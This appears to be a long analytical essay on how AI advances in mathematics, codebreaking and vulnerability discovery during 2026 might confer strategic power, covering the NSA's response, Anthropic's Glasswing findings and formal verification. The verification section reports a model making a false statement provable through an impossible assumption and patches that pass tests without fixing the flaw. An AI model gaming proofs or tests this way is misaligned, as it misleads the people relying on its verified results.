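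OpenAI's release also contains a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, but the improvement is again a tiny reduction in the power of a logarithm. James Cooley and John Tukey made a practical advance on the same calculation in 1965, when they published a method that takes about n log n steps instead of n². For a million samples, that is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion. The method's constant factors are also small, and engineers adopted it at once. Carl Friedrich Gauss had worked out essentially the same method around 1805, but he never published it, and few people noticed it when it appeared after his death. Cooley and Tukey's version found readers at a time when there were computers to run it on.

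An AI company would gain the most from a practical improvement in matrix multiplication, because training and running models consists largely of multiplying matrices. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps for two n × n matrices. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) lists how theorists reduced the exponent, from 2.807 in 1969 to 2.376 in 1990 and 2.371177 in August 2026. OpenAI's October release reduced it to 2.25. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that would mean a thousandth of the schoolbook work if the two methods had equal constant factors, but the factors may be very different. If the new method's constant were 10^20, the schoolbook method would remain faster until the matrices had more than 10^26 rows.

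In November, OpenAI proved that no algorithm can have an exponent below 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, had not expected this kind of result to be much easier than P ≠ NP. Engineers can't run a lower bound, but they can use it to avoid looking for impossible improvements. Refuting a hypothesis can instead give researchers a reason to look for improvements. Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) listed the strong version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis among assumptions that researchers were unlikely to disprove soon. That version would have ruled out a substantially faster way to compute edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one string of text or DNA into another. It was disproved along with the weaker version, so theorists have lost their main reason for thinking that such a method cannot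 exist. Someone still has to find one, and its constants may be just as bad.

### Whether people have to understand the proofs

Three days after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical use for any of its results. He thought this was a poor reason to dismiss them. He argued that if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas in all 372 papers, they would do all sorts of new things with them, some of practical value. But almost nobody understood the proofs at the time.

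Some mathematicians believe that the real product of mathematics has always been understanding. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis (2026) writes that the second-best theorem of his career took only a few pages to prove once he had the right definitions. Finding those definitions was the hard part, and other people later included them in a 700-page book. Klainerman (2026) makes a similar argument from history in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why in terms of the symmetries of the solutions, and his theory transformed algebra. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof.

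*The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) describes a future in which AI is superhuman at mathematics but progress stalls. Litt presents this as something to avoid, not as a forecast. In it, universities still reward papers, so people have AI agents choose and resolve conjectures, and hardly anyone reads the results, sometimes not even the named author. The number of proofs rises, but few people learn anything they could use outside mathematics.

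AI may be able to do the understanding too, a possibility Aaronson raises with evident reluctance. In Litt's story, the models take over theory-building from about 2029. There is already some evidence that AI can explain new results. One of the October papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is even to approximate the answers to many problems. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. OpenAI's Astra answered her question about one component by combining claims from all over the paper. Gasarch (2026) reports in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that his co-blogger Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the proof and got one. Harvey, a specialist in fast multiplication, used long discussions with Claude to understand the new algorithms in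 his field.

Klainerman doubts that AI can invent the concepts that make a new theory possible, which is harder than explaining a proof. In July 2026 the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman predicted that AI would propose new conjectures and insightful definitions within a few years, a prediction Klainerman calls irresponsible. Moshkovitz describes the Unique Games proof as relying on a completely new and bizarre code, so the model can build unfamiliar objects. But it may take years to judge whether its inventions will organise a whole subject, as Galois's did, because that depends on what later mathematicians or models do with them.

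A company or state that wants power values human understanding of its proofs only as a means to that end. If it relies on people to understand the proofs, it must share them with many specialists, and its rivals will learn from them too. It can keep this work private if AI can extract the method and look for uses.

### What is worth keeping secret

Anyone can use a published theorem. Its discoverer gets prestige and perhaps a few months' head start in developing the idea, but competitors can benefit quickly. According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge's timeline of the advances leading to the Riemann proof begins with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6 and ends on November 16. By announcing its result, OpenAI seems to have helped Anthropic reach the most famous proof of the year less than six weeks later.

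Keeping a theorem secret might not preserve the lead either. On November 23, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, and OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Litt also describes three groups producing very similar proofs of one conjecture almost simultaneously, and an OpenAI model reproducing a counterexample found by Claude after Alpöge posted it. He notes that even an announcement reveals a little, because it shows that existing models can solve the problem. A company that wanted to be the only one with a result might therefore have to hide its success as well as the proof.

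A result gives its holder private strategic value if it can stay secret, works almost immediately, and affects something a rival cannot quickly change. A practical attack on a cipher the rival depends on meets all three conditions. A faster algorithm with good constants meets the first two if its owner runs it only in its own data centres, and it lowers the owner's costs without harming anyone. The Riemann proof and the galactic algorithms fail the second condition.

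Keeping a mathematical discovery secret is worth little if the holder doesn't use it. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised an encryption method equivalent to RSA in 1973, four years before RSA's American inventors. The agency kept it classified until 1997. As far as is publicly known, Britain gained very little from the head start, while the version published by the Americans became part of everyday commerce.

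The lack of practical results so far also reflects which questions the companies asked. OpenAI gave its model major open problems, and problems generally become famous among mathematicians because they are deep or hard to solve, whether or not an industry or an army needs the answer. The October results are therefore weak evidence about what the same model would produce if its owner asked it for useful algorithms. An owner that wanted a private advantage would also have good reason not to publish such algorithms.

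## Breaking encryption

Breaking encryption is the most direct way to turn a mathematical result into state power. An intelligence agency can use a method for breaking widely used encryption as soon as it has a fast enough computer, without needing a factory or customers. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The US government's response is the best evidence so far of how much a state cares about such a result.

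### Codes that depend on unproved beliefs

With older ciphers, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange encrypted messages. Public-key encryption lets strangers exchange them by giving each person a linked pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. Digital signatures use similar pairs. The owner signs with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. A phone checks an update's signature before installing it, to confirm that the update came from the manufacturer.

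The two keys are linked by a calculation that is easy in one direction and seems extremely hard in the other. For RSA, the easy direction is multiplying two large primes, and the hard one is recovering them from their product. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the web, relies on a different problem of the same kind. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. Cryptographers believe they are because skilled people have spent decades looking for a fast method without finding one. Pimpale (2026) calls such assumptions shaky in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*. October's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis showed that AI can overturn a belief with similar support.

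A full break is very easy to check. To test whether someone can recover private keys, a researcher generates a new key pair, hands over the public key and sees whether the private key comes back. Shorter keys provide easier versions of the same test, so a search for an attack can also measure partial progress. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the discoverers of an attack that runs in a few hours can send the code to anyone who doubts them. A modest speed-up is harder to check because the improved attack may still take longer than any computer could run, in which case someone has to prove that it would work.

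A state that finds a way to break an encryption system can test it in secret and be certain that it works, whereas mathematicians had to see the Riemann proof before they could believe it. Most of the value depends on secrecy, because publishing the method would give rivals the same ability and prompt the targets to change their codes.

### What happened in 2026

The United States was already replacing its public-key encryption before the AI findings, because a large quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve encryption. The replacement, post-quantum cryptography, relies on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly. Many of these involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order to speed up the change, and the White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*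 (2026) told federal agencies to remove as much of the quantum risk as feasible by December 31, 2030.

On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers found with an AI model. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. The other improved on known attacks against a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

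The more serious findings stayed private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, Axios, 2026) reports that the companies and the government had been talking since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own. The government asked the companies to pause the work.

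On November 30, Anthropic published new research on lattices, which set off false rumours that AI had broken modern encryption. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that independent cryptographers found the new method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical.

Two days later the NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but did not say which. It also said operators should list every place where they use vulnerable cryptography, require post-quantum cryptography in purchase contracts and plan to replace hardware that cannot be upgraded. The same day, the NSA, the White House's cyber office (ONCD) and the civilian cybersecurity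 agency (CISA) said in a joint statement that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said on December 5 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's encryption while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They also said they were adding safeguards so that their models would not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

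Reuters reported on December 6 that the NSA was considering much tighter control of AI codebreaking. The proposed rules would require security clearances for sensitive codebreaking work, limit what commercial users could do with AI models in this field, and let the NSA see significant findings first (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*).

Accounts of the pause differ. The New York Times reported that some weeks before December 3, the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had almost stopped in November, while The Information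 reported OpenAI's pause on November 30. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) dates the order to the week of the public warning, which is hard to reconcile with pauses that began earlier. A request in the autumn followed by a firm order in December would fit all these dates, but nobody has reported that sequence. The companies' joint statement does not mention a pause.

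### Weakened, broken or breakable

Both companies and the government confirm that the weaknesses exist. The companies say the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST, the American civilian standards agency. According to the press accounts Faisal summarises, nobody broke RSA-2048, the version of RSA that uses 2,048-bit keys.

Claims about what the researchers did weaken are less certain. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, a very common elliptic curve, was "broken". Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected encryption library, inferred something similar from the list of codes in the NSA's guidance. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare received a government briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Rob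 Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. No official source has named an algorithm.

Cryptographers also call a code broken if an attack takes noticeably fewer steps than the code's designers intended, even if nobody could carry out the attack. The best published method for recovering a P-256 private key takes about 2^128 steps. The table shows how long different attacks would take on an imaginary machine that performs 10^18 steps a second, and on a rival's machine that is a thousandth as fast.

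| Steps needed per key | Fast machine | Rival's machine |
|---|---|---|
| 2^128 | 11 trillion years | 11 quadrillion years |
| 2^100 | 40,000 years | 40 million years |
| 2^80 | 14 days | 38 years |
| 2^60 | 1 second | 19 minutes |

An attack that takes 2^100 steps would be a major discovery, but it would not let anyone read a message. If an attack took 2^60 steps, both the side with more computing power and its rival could read almost anything. Having a thousand times as much computing power would be decisive only for attacks in a narrow range around 2^80 steps.

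The most alarming claim in VandeHei's report is that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. He does not say what they would use that power for. If they need it to find a method, they need it only once, and a thief who copied the method could run it with little computing power. If they already have a method and need the power to run it on each key, only someone with that much computing power could use it, even after it was published. Fear of theft makes more sense in the first case, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials worry about China stealing the work.

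### What the holder would gain

A holder of such AI could start by decrypting messages it has already collected. Intelligence agencies record encrypted traffic they cannot yet read, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later", and the NSA says adversaries are already doing this. Switching to new encryption does not protect messages that someone has already copied.

Old encrypted messages can be valuable to codebreakers. During the Second World War, the United States collected Soviet telegrams, and its codebreakers worked on them for decades in a project later called Venona, exploiting a mistake the Soviets had made in producing keys. The telegrams helped expose the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs in 1949. Soviet agents learned of the project and warned Moscow, but changing its current codes could not protect the telegrams the Americans already had.

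Changing encryption quickly protects a target's future messages but not those already recorded. Suppose a target sends the same amount of traffic every year and moves it to new encryption at a steady pace over four years. The holder can then read two years' worth of new messages in total. If the holder also has ten years of recordings, and a message loses half its value every two years, those recordings are worth about as much as 2.8 years of fresh messages. If the target finishes in one year instead of four, the holder can read only half a year's worth of new messages, but the recordings are worth the same as before.

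Reading all this could take a lot of machine time, because modern web connections create a new key for each session and the holder has to repeat the attack for every conversation it wants to read. At two weeks per key, the fast machine in the table would recover 26 keys a year. Its owner would have to choose targets carefully, which takes ordinary intelligence work. Some military and diplomatic links would stay unreadable however much computing power the holder had, because they use shared keys that couriers deliver by hand.

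Signing keys are better targets for an expensive attack. A manufacturer may use one key to sign all the software it sends to millions of devices, and an attacker who recovered that key could make a hostile update look genuine. The NSA is particularly worried about the signatures that protect firmware, the basic software built into a device, because some equipment can't switch to a new signature method during its lifetime.

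Forging signatures is much easier to notice than reading encrypted messages, though. In 2012, security researchers discovered Flame, a spying program that had infected computers in Iran and elsewhere by using a forged Microsoft certificate to pass itself off as a Windows update. Its makers, whom The Washington Post identified as the United States and Israel, had a more advanced mathematical attack on an old signature method than any in the open literature. Microsoft blocked the forged certificates within about a week of the program's exposure. A thief who used a break to empty bitcoin wallets would also be noticed, because the transfers would be public, and the price of the stolen coins would collapse. Wheatley reports that bitcoin lost more than 20% of its value on disclosures that named no algorithm.

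### How soon the targets can change their codes

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to quantum-resistant encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they first planned. Google recommended in March 2026 that everyone finish by 2029. The NSA's rules for new national security equipment take effect on January 1, 2027. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) connects this deadline with the agency's warning. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) also directs American officials to help foreign governments migrate. NIST intends to withdraw approval from the old methods sooner than scheduled.

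The most valuable targets will probably be among the first to finish upgrading their encryption, since a rival's intelligence service has the staff and the motive to move quickly. Hospitals, small governments and old industrial equipment will take much longer. After a few years, a holder may therefore still be able to read a great deal, but little from the adversaries it cares about most. Soghoian fears that the upgrade will be like the worldwide repairs before the year 2000, but rushed, and that important systems will fail during it.

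The NSA gave up part of whatever value a secret break would have had for it when it warned the public. Its reasons are classified, but the United States depends on encryption at least as much as its rivals do, and the agency could not assume that those rivals would miss the same weaknesses. Soghoian raises the possibility that the agency already knew about them. The companies say the weaknesses "have always existed", and only people with access to classified information can say who found them first.

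All of this assumes that the new codes are sound. The computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described a possible world called Minicrypt, in which shared-key ciphers work but secure public-key encryption is impossible. If we live in Minicrypt, migration only moves everyone from one breakable code to another. The November lattice results do not show that we do. Goldwasser (2026) notes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the new attack applies only to certain structured lattices and would need an astronomically large quantum computer.

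### What Allied codebreaking needed besides mathematics

The best-documented example of states secretly breaking encryption and using what they read is from the Second World War. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read much of the German military traffic encrypted with the Enigma machine. They had brilliant mathematicians and some of the first electronic computing equipment, but they also needed radio operators to intercept the messages and sailors to capture key lists from German ships. By early 1945 about 9,000 people worked at Bletchley, many of them translating, indexing and passing on the decrypted messages. Special units delivered the results to commanders in the field and controlled who saw them.

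Commanders then had to use the information without revealing its source. Before attacking a supply convoy in the Mediterranean, the British often sent an aircraft to fly within sight of it, so that the enemy would think the aircraft had found the convoy. Commanders sometimes gave up an opportunity to act in order to protect the source.

Breaking a code can achieve little without the forces to exploit it. In May 1941 the Allied commander on Crete, Bernard Freyberg, received detailed warning of the German airborne invasion but still lost the island. His troops were short of aircraft, radios and heavy weapons. Freyberg's son later wrote that the rules protecting the source had prevented his father from strengthening a vital airfield, while the historian Antony Beevor argues that Freyberg misread a message and prepared for a landing from the sea. A year later, American codebreakers predicted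 a Japanese attack on Midway, and Admiral Nimitz had three aircraft carriers to send. His forces sank four Japanese carriers and lost one.

Codebreakers could also lose access suddenly. In February 1942 German submarines began to use a more complex Enigma, and Bletchley could not read their messages for more than ten months. German codebreakers, meanwhile, were reading an important Allied convoy cipher, which the Allies did not replace until June 1943. German investigators reviewed Enigma's security several times and concluded each time that it was safe. A public warning like the NSA's makes such complacency less likely today.

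Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park and later led the official history of British intelligence, estimated that codebreaking shortened the Second World War by at least two years and perhaps by four. He reasoned that without it the Allies could not have invaded France until 1946. The estimate depends heavily on what else would have happened in those years, since the Soviet army might have defeated Germany alone and the United States had atomic bombs by the summer of 1945. Hinsley acknowledged that such questions had no firm answer.

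Other historians think codebreaking mattered less. John Keegan argued in *Intelligence in War* (2003) that fighting decides wars and that foreknowledge helps only those strong enough to use it. Clay Blair argued in his history of the German submarine campaign that the submarines never came close to cutting off Britain, which would also reduce the credit due to the codebreakers. Even by Hinsley's estimate, codebreaking shortened a war that the Allies already had the means to win.

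Today, AI could do much of the translating and sorting that occupied thousands of people at Bletchley Park, but it would not supply tapped cables, ships or the authority to use them. A company that secretly found a way to break encryption could read very little without access to other people's traffic, so the discovery is worth far more to an agency like the NSA than to the company.

### Whether to slow the research

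Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argues against slowing research. She supports careful disclosure, with time to repair systems before details are published. But she holds that people can trust a code only if it survives determined attacks, and that no one can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which she discloses in her article. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her argument in their joint statement.

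The timing also favours research. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who wrote in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at testing codes, because the world is in the middle of choosing new ones. Finding a flaw in a proposed standard such as HAWK does little harm, but finding it after a billion devices have adopted the standard would be a disaster.

Her argument from scrutiny is weaker when the results stay secret. Outside cryptographers cannot learn from an attack they have not seen, and spies could steal any unpublished method. A pause might therefore help if migration were quick and rivals were far behind. Wheatley cites estimates that the best Chinese models trail American ones by only about 90 days. If a pause delayed everyone's discovery of a practical attack by that long, it would cover a large part of the time that Anthropic and OpenAI need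 to protect their own systems, but only about 6% of the four years that federal agencies have. If Chinese researchers kept working, the pause might not delay them at all.

On this evidence, Goldwasser is probably right about research. The case for control is stronger for storing the findings and limiting what commercial models will do for anyone who asks. Security clearances would be a poor tool because they could exclude many of the companies' foreign researchers, in some cases from work they had begun. The proposed first look would give the NSA time to organise repairs, but also to read other countries' messages before anyone else knew of the weakness, and outsiders would have no way to tell which it was doing.

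## Finding and fixing flaws in software

An intruder can often bypass a computer's encryption, because the software around it contains mistakes that are easier to exploit. A vulnerability is a mistake that lets an outsider read data, change it or take control of the machine. In 2026 AI systems began to find vulnerabilities much faster than people could repair them.

### A crash is easier to check than a repair

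Many flaws make a program crash or access memory it should not. A machine can confirm such a flaw by running the program on the suspect input and checking the result. Each test takes moments, and a data centre can run millions of them. A crash that happens every time is strong evidence that the flaw is real.

Attackers and defenders run the same test to find flaws. When an input causes a failure, an attacker keeps the input, while a defender changes the code so that the input does no harm. A developer can train a model to refuse suspicious requests, but finding flaws takes the same skill whatever the user's purpose.

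Some flaws never cause a crash. If an online shop lets one customer open another's invoices, the program runs normally but breaks a rule that its developers may never have written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such flaws, called logic bugs, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best.

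Repairs are harder to check than crashes, because a good patch must close every route to the flaw without changing the rest of the program's behaviour, and tests cover only the behaviour somebody thought to test. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious flaws. Few of the patches succeeded completely. Some passed the tests without removing the cause, and others changed what the program did. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which probably do better, but someone still has to judge whether a patch is complete.

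### Many more flaws, slightly more attacks

By mid-November, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, attributes most of the rise to AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also mentions changes in how organisations report flaws. In July it cited a forecast of about 66,000 for the whole year, already 46% above the original forecast.

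Microsoft's monthly security updates grew even faster. Qualys' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday, September 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) counts 570 fixes in July, 400 in August and 974 in September. The October update had over 1,400, more than in any full year before 2026, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. Microsoft credits language models for the volume.

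Attacks increased much less. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* found the first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of the number published in the period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. The pace was only about 12% above that of 2025, when VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its list of known exploited flaws. Clubic reported that the share was still near 1.4% in November. If it stays there, the total for 2026 will exceed 1,400, so the number of attacks can grow even if the share does not.

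Attackers also seem to be getting faster. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The magazine reported in October that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to the ratings agency Moody's. On these figures, attackers exploit many flaws before they are patched. However, the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication was about 200 in the first half of 2026, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025.

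### Where the flaws wait

The most detailed record of what happens to flaws after they are found comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to let selected companies and open-source projects search for flaws with its Mythos models. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, and the table shows its figures for November 2. Maintainers, who look after open-source programs, are often volunteers.

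| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed it | 6,009 |
| The maintainer received a report | 5,087 |
| The maintainer replied | 3,635 |
| The maintainer released a fix | 629 |
| Users installed the fix | Unknown |

Anthropic says human review is the slowest step. To save time, the company sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without outside review, and these may include false alarms. Only the other 1,862 reports had gone through the outside firms, although the firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws.

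*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) gives a lower count. It uses Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, which marks only 217 as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had reached maintainers but had not been fixed. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the other count, 629, is higher because it includes every flaw for which the maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never replied to Anthropic. Neither count covers flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products.

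The trend in fixes depends heavily on which count is used. Between early September and early November, Anthropic's models added 11,813 findings while the ledger gained only 15 fixes. But the dashboard's total rose by 208 fixes, from 421 in September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*) to 629. Even at that faster rate, maintainers would need about three years to clear the 4,458 unfixed reports, assuming no new ones arrived. However, more than half of the reports had gone out since September, so many maintainers had only just received them.

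Some of the work is wasted. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had published, 19 described no vulnerability, six were minor and nine still needed assessment. Garrity also found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, whereas maintainers rated only 51.3% of the same flaws that way. Maintainers therefore have to read most of the reports marked urgent to find the half or so that are.

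Companies that can repair their own code fix flaws faster. Techzine reported in May that business customers using Claude Security, an Anthropic product, had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic reported that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual. These companies employ engineers who know the code, and they can send updates to their customers. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) acknowledges that each new finding adds to the burden on open-source maintainers. Google has turned to automated patches to reduce that burden.

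### A private stock for attack

An attacker with a lot of computing power could run the same search and report nothing, building up a stock of secret flaws in the software its rivals use, for spying or sabotage. Public statistics show little of such stocks because they count a flaw only after someone reports it or notices an attack. Even criminals have secret flaws. According to VulnCheck, 56.4% of the flaws linked to ransomware in 2025 were first discovered because attackers were already using them.

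An attacker needs only one flaw to break into a network, so fixing some of the flaws reduces the risk of a break-in by much less than the share fixed. Suppose a network has 100 usable flaws and the attacker has a 5% chance of finding each one. The attacker's chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. If the defender fixes 90 of the flaws, the chance is still 40%. It falls to 5% only when a single flaw remains.

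But a secret flaw may not stay secret, because others can find it too. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study of more than 200 secret flaws, estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of such a stock in a year. That was before the current AI systems existed, and the rate is probably much higher now. In Anthropic's ledger, the number of duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, over a fifth of all entries. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Some of the duplicates may be repeats of Anthropic's own findings, so the ledger does not give an exact rate of rediscovery.

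If outsiders found and fixed 20% of an attacker's stock of flaws every six months, 41% of it would remain after two years, compared with 89% at the old rate. The flaws that only the strongest model can find would last longest. To maintain its stock, an attacker would have to keep searching and keep its lead in models.

Using a flaw can also destroy its value. An intrusion often leaves traces, and a single investigator can use them to identify the flaw and get it patched for everyone. The holder has to choose between using the flaw now and saving it for a war, by which time someone else may have fixed it.

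### Proving that code is safe

A defender with a lot of computing power could instead try to remove a whole class of flaws before anyone attacks. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic describes trying this with a company called Theorem. The two companies started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see if it crashes. Such a test can only show that the inputs it tried were harmless. Claude turned the tests into mathematical statements about all inputs up to a certain size and proved them.

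The project covered 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check in 239 test programs built from these libraries. The proofs apply to the compiled code running one task at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, accepted them.

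The work took a few weeks. People had needed 20 person-years to verify the roughly 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of a small operating system, though that proof gave a much stronger guarantee, that the code does everything its specification requires. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the new proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

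Proofs about software can be so long that they favour whoever has the most computing power. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) used about 1.6 million lines of AI-written proof for the 6,657 lines of code in xv6, a small teaching operating system. That is about 240 lines of proof per line of code. At that ratio, the roughly 40 million lines of the Linux kernel would need nearly 10 billion lines of proof. Writing them out once, at 15 tokens a line, would take about as many tokens as OpenAI's agents used on Navier–Stokes. The real total would be many times larger, because most attempts fail and Linux is far more complicated than xv6, but a leading AI company could afford to start.

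Most servers and personal computers do not use RISC-V. For the more common x86 processors, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what Leip believes is the first published proof covering a complete Linux program of a common type. A defender would also have to install the verified versions and need new proofs whenever the code changed.

### What a proof leaves out

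A program can meet its specification and still be unsafe. The proofs for the 123 libraries rule out crashes and memory errors, but a library with such a proof could still accept a forged certificate or give one user another's files. To rule those out, someone has to write down who may see what, and a proof checker will not detect a rule they forgot.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how badly formal verification can fail when an AI also writes the specification. A researcher gave one model the false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" (the correct answer is 45). The model's formal version required x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. A model rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement in this way instead of reporting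 a bug.

The proof may also depend on a faulty layer beneath the code. The xv6 researchers found a bug in the processor model they had been trusting. Symbolic Software (2026) complains that a formally verified encryption library in ordinary use gave users wrong outputs because of a mistake in a component it relied on. The library's maker replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), which stresses the need to state exactly what a proof covers and what it assumes.

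Because of these gaps, proofs are not a complete defence. But memory errors are among the most dangerous flaws, and eliminating them from important libraries would force attackers to search for logic bugs, where checking is harder for attackers as well as defenders.

### An intrusion that worked

On February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network, which the Ukrainian military used. They got in through a badly configured remote-access device, so they may not have needed a secret flaw. The damage spread well beyond Ukraine. In Germany, operators lost remote control of about 5,800 wind turbines, although the turbines kept generating power.

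Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, said a few weeks later that the attack had caused a huge loss of communications at the start of the war. He later told the journalist Kim Zetter that the military had relied mainly on landlines and used the satellite service as a backup. Starlink terminals began to arrive within days, Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems in about a month, and Russia failed to take Kyiv.

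One case cannot show what a much larger attack would do. An attacker with hundreds of unknown flaws might disable the satellite network, the land lines and the replacements at once. But Russia had complete surprise and months to prepare, and its attack caused at most a few days of confusion, which its army could not exploit.

### Who gains from restricted access

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because it believed no company had developed good enough safeguards for a broad release, Techzine reports. Partners could use the model to search their own products for flaws before attackers had anything as strong. In October, the company merged its restricted programmes into three tiers of access, Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

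Large software companies probably gain the most because they have the engineers to turn an early warning into patches. Customers who install those patches benefit too. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* argues that powerful security tools must not belong only to organisations with "the cash and the headcount", and welcomes free access for open-source maintainers. Free access removes the cost, but it doesn't fix the shortage of people to review and repair code.

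The developer also gains a stock of possible software flaws that an attacker would want. On November 2, Anthropic had nearly 33,000 findings that it had not yet reported to maintainers. Many may be false or trivial, since outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the total. Anthropic gathered the findings to help defend everyone, but a thief could copy them, and a government with legal power over the company might demand them.

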